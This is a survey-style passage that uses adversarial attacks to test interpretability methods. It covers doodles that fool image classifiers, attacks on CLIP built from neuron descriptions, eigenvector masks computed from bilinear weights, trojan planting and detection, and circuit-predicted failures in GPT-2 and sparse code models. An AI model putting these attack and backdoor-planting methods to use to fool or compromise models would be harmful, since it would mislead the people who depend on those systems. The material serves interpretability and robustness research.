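The program moves the control points to lower the classifier's confidence in the correct label, without aiming for any particular wrong one. At each step it also shifts and distorts the curves slightly at random, because a person will not copy them exactly. Once the doodle fools the classifier, the program tries to make it smaller.

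Nara and Matsui attacked two networks that sort photographs into 101 classes, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer called ViT-B/32. They used 400 photographs for each network. Twenty people then copied the doodles that had worked:

| Network | Curves | Computer's doodle worked | Person's copy worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1 | 64 | 52 |
| ResNet-50 | 3 | 247 | 208 |
| ViT-B/32 | 1 | 53 | 35 |
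| ViT-B/32 | 3 | 171 | 131 |

When Filan discussed the attack on Go-playing programs, he took people's ability to carry it out themselves as the sign of understanding. The doodles show that this sign can be misleading, because the twenty people did not need to know anything about the classifier to copy a curve.

In a more demanding experiment, Nara and Matsui looked for regularities in the doodles, stated them as rules, and drew new doodles on other photographs to follow those rules. One rule is that three small circles drawn on a helicopter make the ResNet-50 label it "airplane", and another is that a single line across a wrench makes the network label it "umbrella". Unlike the original doodles, these rules predict a particular wrong label for photographs that the program never altered.

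Nara and Matsui show several successes for each rule, but they give no success rates and do not report trying other marks in the same places. Their analysis of a different attack, in which a doodle changed the classifier's answer for a crab to "ant", shows why testing other marks matters. According to a heat map, the classifier had relied on the lower left part of the crab, which the doodle covered. It then seemed to rely on a leg, which looks like an ant's. If so, the doodle worked by hiding part of the crab, and any mark of that size in that place might have had the same effect.

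### When no person forms the hypothesis

The failure-building test measures whether an interpretation lets people predict failures. It doesn't matter who thought of the interpretation, as long as it exists before the attack. SNAFUE produces ten photographs and no statement about them. A person then looks at the photographs and describes them as "cats" or "red cars". This description comes after the attack has succeeded, so it has not yet predicted anything. To test the description "cats", somebody would have to paste in photographs of other cats and check whether they also fool the classifier.

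Sometimes people cannot describe what makes an attack work. In one attack that made a classifier mistake one breed of dog for another, several of the ten photographs contained brown animals, several contained eyes or noses, and several had blue backgrounds or green grass. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell could not tell which of these features mattered.

They also tried to automate the description, using one program to caption the photographs and ChatGPT to summarise the captions, but people were clearly better at this at the time. The automated method worked for cats and children. For the black and white birds that led the classifier to answer "killer whale", the summary mentioned birds but not their colours, and ChatGPT found no common theme in a set of striped objects.

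Some later work still leaves this step to people. In *From What to How* (2025), a program flagged internal components of CLIP that contributed more strongly than expected to wrong answers, and the researchers then inspected the concepts behind them. They found more than 220 failures, some from words with two meanings, such as "crane".

In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) first used a computer to interpret the neurons. CLIP represents images and texts as vectors in the same space, and it gives an image the label whose vector is most similar to the image's. For each neuron, they estimated the direction in which it shifts the image's vector through its effect on later layers, then approximated that direction as a weighted sum of the vectors of a few words. One neuron's words included "yacht" and "cabriolet".

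To make CLIP mistake one class for another, they took the difference v between the vectors of the wrong label and the correct one. They selected the 100 neurons whose directions were most closely aligned with v, and scored each word j by

w_j = Σ γ_jn · (v · r_n),

where the sum runs over these neurons and γ_jn is the weight of word j in the description of neuron n. A language model then wrote scenes that combined the correct object with high-scoring words, avoiding anything related to the wrong label, and an image generator drew them. People took part only to discard pictures that lacked the correct object or contained the wrong one.

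The experiment had the kind of controls that most copy-paste attacks lack. Gandelsman and colleagues repeated the procedure with 100 random neurons, and again with words chosen only because their vectors were similar to v. The table gives the average number of pictures, out of 100, that fooled CLIP when it had to choose between the two labels:

| Correct label → wrong label | Random neurons | Similar words | Words from relevant neurons |
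|---|---|---|---|
| horse → automobile | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5.3 |
| dog → deer | 0.3 | 3.3 | 22.7 |
| bird → frog | 0.3 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| ship → truck | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| ship → automobile | 1.3 | 1.3 | 7.0 |

Most attacks failed, and for birds and frogs, the advantage of words from relevant neurons over similar words was within the variation between runs. In the other four rows, the words from relevant neurons did at least five times as well as either control. The descriptions therefore contained information about CLIP, although no person had read them. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest using such attacks to measure interpretability techniques, reasoning that better understanding leads to better attacks.

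The closest successor to the optimised patches produces no description at all. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, studied vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They looked for images that make a model answer "yes" when asked whether it can see an object that is not there. Their program adjusts the input of an image generator to minimise

−log p(model answers "yes") − log(1 − p(detector finds the object)).

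The detector is a separate network that locates objects. The second term serves much the same purpose as the disguise terms of 2021. The program then searches billions of web images for real photographs that resemble the optimised image. It keeps those that also fool the model and checks whether similar photographs fool it too.

Across three models and 380 objects, the researchers found more than 19,000 clusters of such photographs, containing about 950,000 images. When they checked 3,800 images found for one model, the supposedly absent object was visible in 5.2%, and another 7.8% were ambiguous.

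They also ran a version that starts from a language model's guesses about what might cause the mistake. The guesses led to about 7,500 clusters, most of them easy to explain, such as pictures of water cannons that a model classified as a fireboat. The optimised images led to about 11,800, including photographs of beads that one model classified as a leopard. Augustin and colleagues mention that beads with a leopard pattern exist, but those in the photographs had no such pattern. The cluster supports the prediction that similar photographs of beads will also fool the model, but it doesn't explain why they would or establish how similar they must be.

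*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes a program, SAIA, that also forms and tests the hypotheses. SAIA uses a language model with tools for generating and editing images and for running the network under study. It proposes an attribute that the network may rely on, runs experiments to test this, and states a conclusion in words. A second language model then uses the conclusion to describe new images that should score high and others that should score low. If the scores do not differ enough, SAIA revises its conclusion and starts again.

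The images in the second group contain the right object without the attribute, so if they score low, the classifier has failed in the way the conclusion predicted. For example, SAIA concluded that CLIP recognises teachers by their classrooms, which implies that CLIP should do worse on teachers elsewhere. A person can read this conclusion, use it and try to refute it, so it is a full interpretation even though no person thought of it.

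Li and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 artificial models with a known, built-in dependence. SAIA's conclusions predicted the models' scores better as it revised them, and better than the conclusions of programs that did not revise. The researchers then built ten models that each depended on two attributes. SAIA found both attributes in 80% of cases when a model required both, but in only 20% when either one was enough, probably because it stopped after finding the first.

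The program also did worse on dependences that contradict common associations, such as an apron detector that responds only to aprons worn by men. Li and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias in the language model, which has learned ordinary expectations about the world. Casper and colleagues had hoped in 2021 that automation would keep human preconceptions out of the interpretation, but a language model trained on human writing reintroduces many of them.

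Programs can now find such descriptions without looking inside the network. In *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026), one language model criticises a description of an image, another rewrites it, and an image generator draws each version. These models receive no information about the classifier except the probability it gives to the chosen label. The resulting descriptions revealed misleading associations in classifiers of birds and faces, and *UNBOX* reports results competitive with methods that use the network's weights and activations. The descriptions can help a person predict when a classifier will fail, but they do not identify any neuron or connection that produces the failure.

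## How can inputs that fool a network be computed from its weights?

The attacks with baseballs, traffic lights and generated patches all required running the network. In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) calculated an attack from the weights alone. They worked out which pixel patterns raise a small handwritten-digit classifier's score for a chosen digit, and turned these into adversarial masks. An adversarial mask is a fixed pattern added to many inputs to push the network towards one chosen wrong answer.

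The calculation is possible only because the network contains an unusual kind of layer.

### A layer that multiplies

An ordinary neuron replaces a negative sum with zero. Whether the sum is negative depends on the input, so no simple formula in the weights describes how two pixels jointly affect the output for every image. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues explain in their short summary, *Weight-based interpretability*, that the only way to find out what such a neuron does is to give it an input and observe the result.

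A bilinear layer has no such cut-off. It computes two weighted sums for each neuron and multiplies them:

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx).

Here x is the list of inputs, W and V are tables of weights, and ⊙ multiplies the lists Wx and Vx entry by entry. If w is one row of W and r is the same row of V, that row's neuron computes (w·x)(r·x), where w·x stands for w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. Doubling every input quadruples the result, so the layer is not linear, but the same formula holds for every input.

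Many language models already use a similar layer called SwiGLU, which also applies a nonlinear function to one of the two sums. In 2023, Lee Sharkey, a co-author of the 2024 paper, suggested that leaving out this function would make networks easier to interpret.

### From weights to patterns

Multiplying out the two sums gives one term for each pair of inputs:

(w·x)(r·x) = Σ w_j r_k x_j x_k, summed over all j and k.

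The weight of the pair (j, k) is w_j r_k. The score of a digit is a weighted sum of the neurons, so it also has one weight for each pair of inputs. If Q is the square table of these weights, the score is

s(x) = xᵀQx = Σ Q_jk x_j x_k.

A researcher can compute such a table for any output of interest, including the difference between two digits' scores.

The table contains more information than the network uses. Since x_j x_k and x_k x_j are the same number, only the total Q_jk + Q_kj affects the score, and one can replace both entries with their average. More formally, any square table splits into a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part:

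Q = ½(Q + Qᵀ) + ½(Q − Qᵀ).

The second part, A, is antisymmetric, meaning that swapping its rows and columns reverses its sign (Aᵀ = −A). Since xᵀAx is a single number, transposing leaves it unchanged, so xᵀAx = xᵀAᵀx = −xᵀAx. Only zero equals its own negative, so the antisymmetric part contributes nothing for any input x.

From here on, Q means the symmetric part. Every symmetric table has a set of eigenvectors v₁, v₂, …, which are directions that the table stretches or flips without turning: Qvᵢ = λᵢvᵢ. They have length one and are perpendicular to each other, and the numbers λᵢ are their eigenvalues. In terms of these, the score becomes

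s(x) = λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + … .

Each eigenvector is a pattern, and vᵢ·x measures how well the input matches it. A match raises the score if λᵢ is positive and lowers it if λᵢ is negative. Because vᵢ·x is squared, an input that matches the negative of the pattern has the same effect as one that matches the pattern.

A single neuron that multiplies two inputs, x₁x₂, shows how the positive and negative terms work together. Its symmetric table has zeros on the diagonal and ½ elsewhere, with eigenvalues ½ and −½, so

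x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)².

If both inputs are 1, the first term is 1 and the second is 0. If only one input is 1, both terms are ¼ and cancel. Anyone who looked only at the positive pattern, x₁ + x₂, would conclude that the neuron responds to either input, when it needs both.

### Patterns for handwritten digits

Pearce and colleagues trained their network on MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The network multiplies the pixels p by a weight matrix E, passes the result x = Ep to one bilinear layer, and combines that layer's outputs into ten scores. Since v·(Ep) = (Eᵀv)·p, each eigenvector v corresponds to an image, Eᵀv.

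For each digit, only a small fraction of the eigenvalues were far from zero. The patterns with the largest positive eigenvalues resembled the digit or a stroke typical of it. For the digit 5, the first two responded to the top horizontal stroke at slightly different heights, and the next two to the lower part. The patterns with negative eigenvalues were harder to read, but generally picked out signs that the digit was not a 5, such as an upward curve at the top right. When the researchers retrained the network from a different starting point, they found much the same patterns. The top ones had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 (1 would mean they were identical).

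In an earlier paper, *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) had found that keeping only ten eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by less than 1%. They also found that the three images that most activated the pattern with the largest positive eigenvalue for the digit 1 were all 4s, so naming the pattern after its digit would have been misleading. They expected the top negative pattern, which responded to horizontal lines in the middle of the image, to cancel this response to 4s.

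### From a pattern to a mask

The obvious way to make the network answer "3" is to add a pattern for 3 to the image. But patterns for different digits overlap, so this would raise other digits' scores as well. Pearce and colleagues wanted a mask that activates one pattern and leaves the others alone. For a set of patterns v₁, v₂, …, the mask mᵢ should satisfy

vⱼ·mᵢ = 1 if j = i, and 0 otherwise.

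To find such masks, one stacks the patterns as the rows of a table S and computes its pseudoinverse S⁺, which generalises the inverse to tables that are not square. If no pattern is a combination of the others, column i of S⁺ is the shortest mask that meets the condition.

Adding the mask with strength t changes pattern i's contribution from λᵢ(vᵢ·x)² to λᵢ(vᵢ·x + t)² and does not change those of the other patterns in the set. Pearce and colleagues used the top ten positive eigenvectors as their set. The mask can still change the contributions of eigenvectors outside this set, including all the negative ones.

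### An example with two pixels

Suppose an image x has two pixels and a network has two classes, A and B. The score for A is (v₁·x)² with v₁ = (1, 0), and the score for B is (v₂·x)² with v₂ = (0.6, 0.8). The image x = (1, 0) scores 1 for A and 0.36 for B, so the network classifies it as A.

The mask for B is m₂ = (0, 1.25). It satisfies v₁·m₂ = 0 and v₂·m₂ = 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. Adding t·m₂ to the image leaves A's score at 1 and changes B's to (0.6 + t)², which exceeds 1 once t passes 0.4. At t = 0.4, the change to the image has length 0.4 × 1.25 = 0.5.

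A gradient attack takes a different route. From this image, the difference between B's score and A's rises fastest in the direction (−0.8, 0.6). A step of length 0.5 in that direction leads to the point (0.6, 0.3), where both scores are 0.36. The gradient step is therefore exactly as long as the mask but works by lowering A instead of raising B. The table compares these two changes with three others, giving the length at which the two scores become equal:

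| Change to the image | Length | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the mask m₂ | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Subtract the mask m₂ | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Add the pattern v₂ itself | 1.00 | 2.56 | 2.56 |
| Follow the gradient from the original image | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Take the shortest possible route | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Adding the pattern itself requires a change vector twice as long as adding the mask does, because the pattern also contains the first pixel, which raises A's score.

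Subtracting the mask is much less efficient than adding it. The image already matches v₂ to a degree of 0.6, and subtraction has to undo this match before it can build up the opposite one, so t must pass 1.6. The same thing can happen when an attacker adds one fixed mask to many images. The mask works well on images that already match the pattern in the same direction, but may at first lower the target's score on the rest.

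The example also shows why a mask can look different from its pattern. The pattern v₂ uses both pixels, but the mask leaves out the first one because class A uses it too. The more two patterns overlap, the less of its own pattern a mask can use, and the longer it has to be. If two patterns have length one and overlap v₁·v₂ = c, the mask's length is 1/√(1 − c²), which is 1.25 for c = 0.6 and about 2.3 for c = 0.9.

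### The attacks on the digit classifier

Pearce and colleagues built masks in this way for the digit 3, without any training and without running the network. They added the masks to images of digits and measured how often the network still classified the images correctly and how often it classified them as the intended digit. They averaged the results over masks from the top three eigenvectors.

The network in this test had some protection because the researchers had added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 to its input images during training. For comparison, they shuffled the pixels of each mask at random. A shuffled mask contains the same values, so it disturbs the image by the same total amount.

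The masks lowered accuracy significantly more than shuffled masks, and the network wrongly answered "3" more often. Pearce and colleagues plot both rates but don't state the percentages in the text. The rise in wrong answers of "3" is more informative than the drop in accuracy, because the researchers had chosen that digit in advance.

The shuffled masks are an imperfect control because shuffling turns a mask into speckle, much like the noise in the training images. A network trained to ignore speckle may resist shuffled masks for that reason alone. Masks for other digits would be a stricter test, since they have just as much structure and should make the network output those digits rather than 3.

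The second attack used a network trained without noise. Its top patterns had large weights on a few pixels near the edge of the image, where handwriting rarely reaches. Pearce and colleagues took this as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the network had learned accidental features of its training images. A mask limited to pixels near the edge that are active in fewer than 1% of images also had a stronger effect than the random baseline.

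They say a person can construct this mask by hand rather than by optimisation, because the faulty pattern is visible in the eigenvectors. The mask also clearly qualifies as an adversarial example, since it leaves the digit in the middle of the image untouched and a careful person would read the digit as before. Besides the weights, the attack requires knowing which pixels the images rarely use.

Pearce and colleagues do not report a comparison with gradient attacks, so it is unclear how strong their masks are. A gradient attack on a single image would probably need a smaller change, since it can adapt to that image. A fairer comparison would be with one mask optimised to work on many images. For judging the interpretation, however, an attack's strength matters less than how it changes the scores. In the two-pixel example, the mask and the gradient step change the answer at the same length,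 but one raises B's score and the other lowers A's, a difference visible only in the scores.

### What the attacks confirm

An attack is evidence only for claims it could have refuted. It follows from algebra that the eigenvectors give exactly the same scores as the original layer, and so does the mask's effect on its own pattern, so no experiment was needed to establish either.

The attacks could still have failed, because a digit's score depends on many patterns and the mask leaves only some of them alone. Negative patterns can be decisive. In one case Pearce and colleagues examined, a badly drawn 5 matched the positive patterns for 5, 6 and 8 about equally well, and the network answered correctly only because the negative patterns lowered the score for 5 least. If such effects had usually outweighed the mask, the mask would have changed few answers. Its success therefore supports the causal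 claim that these few directions strongly influence the network's answers.

The attack's success is hardly any evidence for the descriptions that people attach to the directions. Suppose someone calls a pattern "a detector for the top stroke of a 5". The calculation of the mask doesn't use that description, so the mask would work equally well if the description were wrong. Pearce and colleagues also note that the mask for 3 does not resemble a 3, although the eigenvector does, so the mask's appearance doesn't support such descriptions either.

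Testing the description would require designing an image from it. For example, one could add a horizontal stroke to the top of other digits and check whether this raises the score for 5 more than adding the same stroke elsewhere. The researchers came close to such a test when they examined a 2 that the network had read as a 7. They concluded that the network recognises a 2 mostly by its bottom line and top curve, and this 2 had only part of each. But they came up with this explanation after seeing the mistake, and they do not report drawing new 2s to test it.

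The paper does offer other evidence for what the eigenvectors mean, including from a puzzle where the network's true rule was known. It also compares its masks to "non-robust features", patterns that help a network predict the right label but that small changes can disturb.

The mask on the border more directly tests an interpretation, which is that the network relies on accidental marks near the edge of the image. This implies that marks near the edge can change the answer even when the digit is intact. If the network relied only on the strokes of the digit, the same marks should have little effect. A person can understand and use this prediction without knowing what an eigenvector is. The interpretation determined where to put the mask, though its exact values still came from the eigenvectors.

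The overfitting interpretation could also be tested by comparing networks trained in different ways. In the earlier paper, adding noise inside the network during training removed the large weights near the edge and raised accuracy on new images from 98.05% to 98.34%. In the later one, adding noise to the input images had a similar effect on the patterns. Shifting, rotating or blurring the training images did not remove the patches near the edge, and neither did dropout, a common remedy for overfitting that switches off random neurons during training. If the interpretation is right, masks on the border should fool networks trained with dropout or with shifted, rotated or blurred images, but have much less effect on networks trained with noise. Pearce and colleagues do not report this comparison.

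### Networks with more than one layer

The digit classifier has a single bilinear layer. Later researchers have extended the decomposition to deeper networks, but none of the follow-ups discussed here reports a mask computed this way for those networks.

The algebra becomes much less convenient with a second layer. Each eigenvector of the second layer responds to a combination of the first layer's outputs, and that combination has eigenvectors of its own. If the two layers follow each other directly, a digit's score is

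s(x) = Σ μ_k [Σ λ_kj (v_kj·x)²]²,

where the inner sum runs over j and the outer sum over k. With one layer, strengthening a match with a positive pattern always raises the score. With two, the effect depends on the rest of the image. Suppose μ_k is positive and the expression in square brackets is −2. If a mask raises it to −1, its square falls from 4 to 1, so the score falls too. The same mask would raise the score of an image for which the brackets start at 2.

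The number of patterns also grows quickly with each added layer. The networks in the 2024 precursor had 300-dimensional layers, so each digit had up to 300 patterns with one layer, 90,000 with two and 27 million with three. Pearce and colleagues concluded there that a full decomposition was unlikely to be useful for very large models.

The researchers decomposed a two-layer network and found that most digits had one important positive and one important negative eigenvector in the second layer. The positive eigenvector contained sharp strokes of the digit, and the negative one contained a vague outline of it. They hypothesised that this helps the network reject lookalikes, because a lookalike matches the outline, which lowers the score, but lacks the sharp strokes that would raise it. They did not draw any lookalikes to test this.

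Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, trained a network with three bilinear layers on SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers that is harder than MNIST. The network reached 85.4% accuracy, compared with 87.3% for an ordinary network of the same depth and 23% for a purely linear one. They could not simply reuse the single-layer method, but they found that the first two layers behaved almost linearly. About 90% of the weight in these layers came from products in which one factor was a constant, and multiplying by a constant is linear.

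This allowed Dooms and colleagues to trace the most important patterns of the last layer back to the pixels, where they looked like digits. One could try to compute masks from these pictures, but the team reports no such attack. It might fail because tracing a pattern back this way ignores the remaining interactions in the first two layers, a problem that did not arise with one layer. Those interactions may be small on ordinary photographs and much larger on a photograph with an unusual mask.

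There is some direct evidence that depth makes special inputs harder to find. *Naturally learned behaviors in deep MLPs resist detection*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes networks trained to recognise 16 secret strings of zeros and ones. The researchers then tried to recover the strings with several search methods. In one version of the training, the other strings were random. In another, many of them were near misses that differed from a secret in only a few places. The table shows how many of the 16 secrets the best search method found on average:

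| Hidden layers | Bilinear, random strings | Bilinear, near misses | Ordinary, near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.75 | 12.75 | 16 |
| 2 | 14.75 | 0.25 | 4.25 |
| 3 | 12 | 0.5 | 2 |

Depth alone did little to hinder the search in bilinear networks, but depth combined with near misses almost stopped it from working. The researchers did not try masks from eigenvectors, and recovering an exact string is much harder than pushing an image towards a wrong digit, which many different masks could do. The results therefore only suggest that such masks may be harder to compute for deeper networks. They are more relevant to trojans, whose triggers may be as specific as the secret strings.

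In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) found a way to detect a trojan from the weights of a bilinear network, but not to reconstruct its trigger. They compared two networks' weights after removing the parts that don't affect the output, such as the antisymmetric part of Q. Their measure is 1 exactly when the two networks compute the same function, apart from a positive scaling factor.

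In one experiment, researchers trained a single-layer network on SVHN, then planted a trojan by adding a small black diamond to some training images and labelling them "9". The trigger worked 96% of the time, while accuracy on clean test images remained at 81%. To test whether similarity measures could detect the change, they saved copies of the network before and after planting the trojan, and calculated how much more similar copies from the same phase were than copies from different phases. Comparing outputs on clean images gave a difference of only 0.09, while their own measure gave 0.24 for the whole network and 0.43 for the part that computes the score for "9".

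The method can show that something about the digit 9 has changed, which would help an investigator decide where to look. It needs a copy of the network from before the change, and it does not produce an image that sets off the trojan. The researchers acknowledge that they have stronger evidence that the method detects changes than that it identifies the components responsible. A natural next step would be to check whether the diamond appears in the eigenvectors of the change. They also used their measure to follow changes in a language model with two attention layers during training, but they did not build an attack on it.

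### Ordinary networks

Most networks in use are not bilinear, and attacks on them that resemble the masks need more than the weights. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, come closest. They studied networks of ordinary neurons on MNIST. If z is the list of sums in one layer, replacing the negative entries with zero has the same effect as the calculation

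z − v(v·z),

where v is the negative part of z, scaled to length one. For z = (3, −4, −3), for example, v is (0, −0.8, −0.6) and v·z is 5, so the result is (3, 0, 0). Johnson and Rim trace the vector v of each layer back through the weights below it to the pixels. This gives a small set of directions, one for each layer except the last, in which they expect the network to be easy to disturb.

To check this, they removed the part of existing adversarial changes that lay along these directions. The attacks' success rate fell from 28.01% to 9.20%, compared with 25.42% when they removed the same number of random directions instead. This is good evidence that the directions matter, and random directions are a more demanding control than shuffled pixels.

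However, v depends on z, which depends on the image. The calculation therefore requires running the network on each image and gives different directions each time, whereas a mask from a bilinear layer is the same for all images. Johnson and Rim also do not describe what the directions represent. Like the first mask for the digit 3, the attack does not require anyone to state an interpretation.

Other methods start from the Jacobian, a table of how quickly each activation or score changes with each pixel. In ordinary networks this table also varies from image to image. In 2018, *Art of Singular Vectors and Universal Adversarial Perturbations* used the Jacobians of hidden layers, computed on only 64 images, to find fixed patterns that fool deep image classifiers on many photographs. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations* (2025) uses the Jacobian of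 the scores to make a network rank several chosen labels in a chosen order, but finds a separate pattern for each image by repeated optimisation.

### Bilinear layers in language models

Another option is to build large models out of bilinear layers. The loss in performance appears to be small. When Pearce and colleagues trained a small language model, SwiGLU needed 6% less training data than bilinear layers to reach the same performance, but the difference nearly vanished when both versions trained for the same amount of time. They also converted TinyLlama, an existing 1.1-billion-parameter model, to bilinear layers by gradually removing the curved function, which made its predictions slightly worse. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) proposes a modified function intended to match SwiGLU while preserving the structure that makes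 bilinear weights readable.

A language model with bilinear layers is still harder to understand from its weights than the digit classifier. It also contains attention layers, and the inputs and outputs of its middle layers do not come with labels like "3" or "5". Pearce and colleagues obtained labels from sparse autoencoders, which they had to train on the model's activations over a collection of text, so the analysis no longer relies on the weights alone.

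With this help they found a small circuit in a six-layer language model they had trained on children's stories. When a negation such as "not" appears with a negative word such as "bad", the circuit makes a positive word more likely to come next. Like the neuron that computes x₁x₂, it has one large positive eigenvalue (0.62) and one large negative one (−0.66), whose effects roughly cancel unless both kinds of word are present. The two eigenvectors alone predicted the strength of the circuit's output fairly well, with a correlation of 0.76 on text where the circuit was active. The researchers say they picked this circuit as a favourable example, and they did not use it to construct sentences that the model would get wrong.

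## Have circuits found in language models predicted the models' mistakes?

Two teams have each used a circuit to predict which ordinary text a language model would get wrong. One circuit chooses between two names, and the other counts brackets in computer code. Pearce and colleagues did not make this kind of prediction with their negation circuit.

### Repeating both names

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". A language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit. Across 100,000 sentences of this kind, the right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the wrong name's, a difference that makes the right name about 35 times as probable. The right name scored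 higher in 99.3% of the sentences.

They looked for the attention heads responsible. An attention head is a unit that copies information from earlier words to later ones, and GPT-2 small has 144 of them. The researchers replaced a head's output with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names, let the change reach only chosen later parts of the network, and recorded how the logit difference changed. This led them to a circuit of 26 heads, which works roughly as follows:

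1. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has appeared before.
2. At the end of the text, other heads use this to turn attention away from "John".
3. A last group of heads copies the name that still receives attention, "Mary", to the output.

The model thus finds the receiver by eliminating the repeated name, so repeating both names might mislead it. One such text says that John and Mary went to the store, adds that "Mary had a good day", and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to". A careful person would still answer "Mary", since John is unlikely to give the milk to himself. As a control, Wang and colleagues inserted a similar sentence about John instead.

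| Text | Logit difference | Probability of the right name | Wrong name scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra sentence | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Extra sentence about John | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Extra sentence about Mary | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

An extra sentence might confuse a small model by making the text longer, interrupting the story or moving the first mention of both names further from the end. The control sentence about John does all three, yet the model did slightly better with it than without it. The repetition of "Mary" in particular therefore hurts the model's performance, as the circuit implies.

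The control does not show that anyone needed the circuit. A rule that the model prefers whichever name has appeared less often also predicts a strong preference for "Mary" in the first two rows and a weak one in the third, and someone could guess that rule without examining the network's internals. A text with three Johns and two Marys would help distinguish the two explanations. The counting rule predicts that the preference for "Mary" returns, while a circuit that eliminates every repeated name gives no reason to expect this. Wang and colleagues do not report such a test, but they acknowledge that someone could have found their examples without the circuit, given enough effort.

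The three steps predicted the direction of the effect but not its size. Taken literally, they eliminate both names and leave the model with no preference, so the wrong name should get the higher logit about half the time. It did so 23.4% of the time, and about a third of the original logit difference remained.

An earlier experiment could have provided a rough forecast. Wang and colleagues had found that the heads in step 2 pass on two signals, one about where the repeated name first stood and one about which name it was. By altering these signals separately, they showed that the logit difference was approximately

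2.31p + 0.99t,

where p is 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it is reversed, and t is 1, 0 or −1 if the name signal is correct, unrelated or reversed. If the second "Mary" had cancelled both signals completely, p and t would be 0 and so would the difference. The measured 1.23 suggests that it cancelled them only partly, although the formula was not designed for texts in which both names are repeated.

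The researchers found that the heads in step 2 attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John". This fits the idea behind the attack, but none of the sentences they had used to find the circuit contained this pattern. They write that they do not fully understand the mechanisms behind these examples, and their separate tests had already shown that the circuit was incomplete.

### Counting brackets

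Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, made circuits easier to find by training small language models on Python code with most of the weights forced to zero, leaving as few as one in a thousand nonzero. To find the circuit for a task, a program removed as many parts of the model as it could while the rest still performed the task, fixing each removed part at its average activation. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, "dense" models that predicted text equally well.

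One task was to close a Python list, which is enclosed in square brackets and may contain other lists. A flat list such as `[5, 3]` ends with one bracket, while a nested list such as `[[5, 3]]` ends with two, so the model has to track how deeply the list is nested.

The circuit first produces a signal b at every token, meaning every word, number or punctuation mark. In simplified form, b is 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for anything else. An attention head then gives each of the n tokens so far a score s and computes

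d = Σ αᵢbᵢ, where αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / [exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ)].

In this head the scores are almost equal, so every weight αᵢ is close to 1/n, and d is roughly the share of tokens that are opening brackets. A second head, two layers later, compares d with a threshold, and the model writes two closing brackets if d is above it.

The model therefore uses a share where the task calls for a count. An example with invented numbers and a threshold of 0.15 shows what follows:

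| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Share | Model treats the list as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | flat (correct) |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | nested (correct) |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | flat (wrong) |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | nested (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues predicted both kinds of mistake, and both occurred. They put the stray bracket in a code comment, which Python ignores. In their example, the model closed a flat list with two brackets after the comment "Don't get distracted: [". For the other attack, they made nested lists longer, up to about 70 elements, and the model began to close them with a single bracket. As the lists grew, the activation that carries d fell in proportion to 1/n, and the researchers report that the mistakes followed this decline exactly.

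They also demonstrated the effect of long lists on the whole model, not just on the circuit they had cut out of it. The circuit is a simplification, so they would have learned little about the model from a prediction that held only for the circuit. Their diagram shows 7 parts and 4 connections, but it leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons that they judged inessential, and they rescaled two activations to make up for redundant parts they had removed.

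The match between d and the mistakes is better internal evidence than Wang and colleagues had, but it doesn't show that the fall in d causes the mistakes. Because d falls whenever a list gets longer, it would match any mistake that becomes more common with length, whatever the cause. A stricter test would keep the list long, set d by hand to its value for a short list, and check whether the model writes two brackets again. Gao and colleagues replaced activations to check their descriptions of the circuit's parts, but they do not report this experiment.

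Combining the attacks would be another test of the circuit. In the invented example, a stray bracket fools the model only while the text has at most 13 tokens, because 2/13 is above 0.15 and 2/14 is below it. Adding harmless words to the comment should therefore make the model close the flat list correctly. If long or untidy code simply confused the model, we would expect the opposite. The circuit as described also ignores closing brackets, so a complete list earlier in the file should mislead the model as much as a stray bracket. Gao and colleagues don't report either test, or a control using a comment without a bracket.

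Long lists also fooled dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues conclude that the attack is not specific to sparse models. The dense models may also compute an average, or they may fail on long lists for another reason. The researchers do not describe looking inside the dense models to find out. The same uncertainty arose when Mu and Andreas's picture of blue water fooled several image classifiers.

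Gao and colleagues chose three of their 20 tasks for close study because the circuits looked simple, and spent about a day of work on each. They are "reasonably confident" in their account of the bracket circuit. They estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, so they don't expect to train a leading model this way.

### A circuit that predicts mistakes the model does not make

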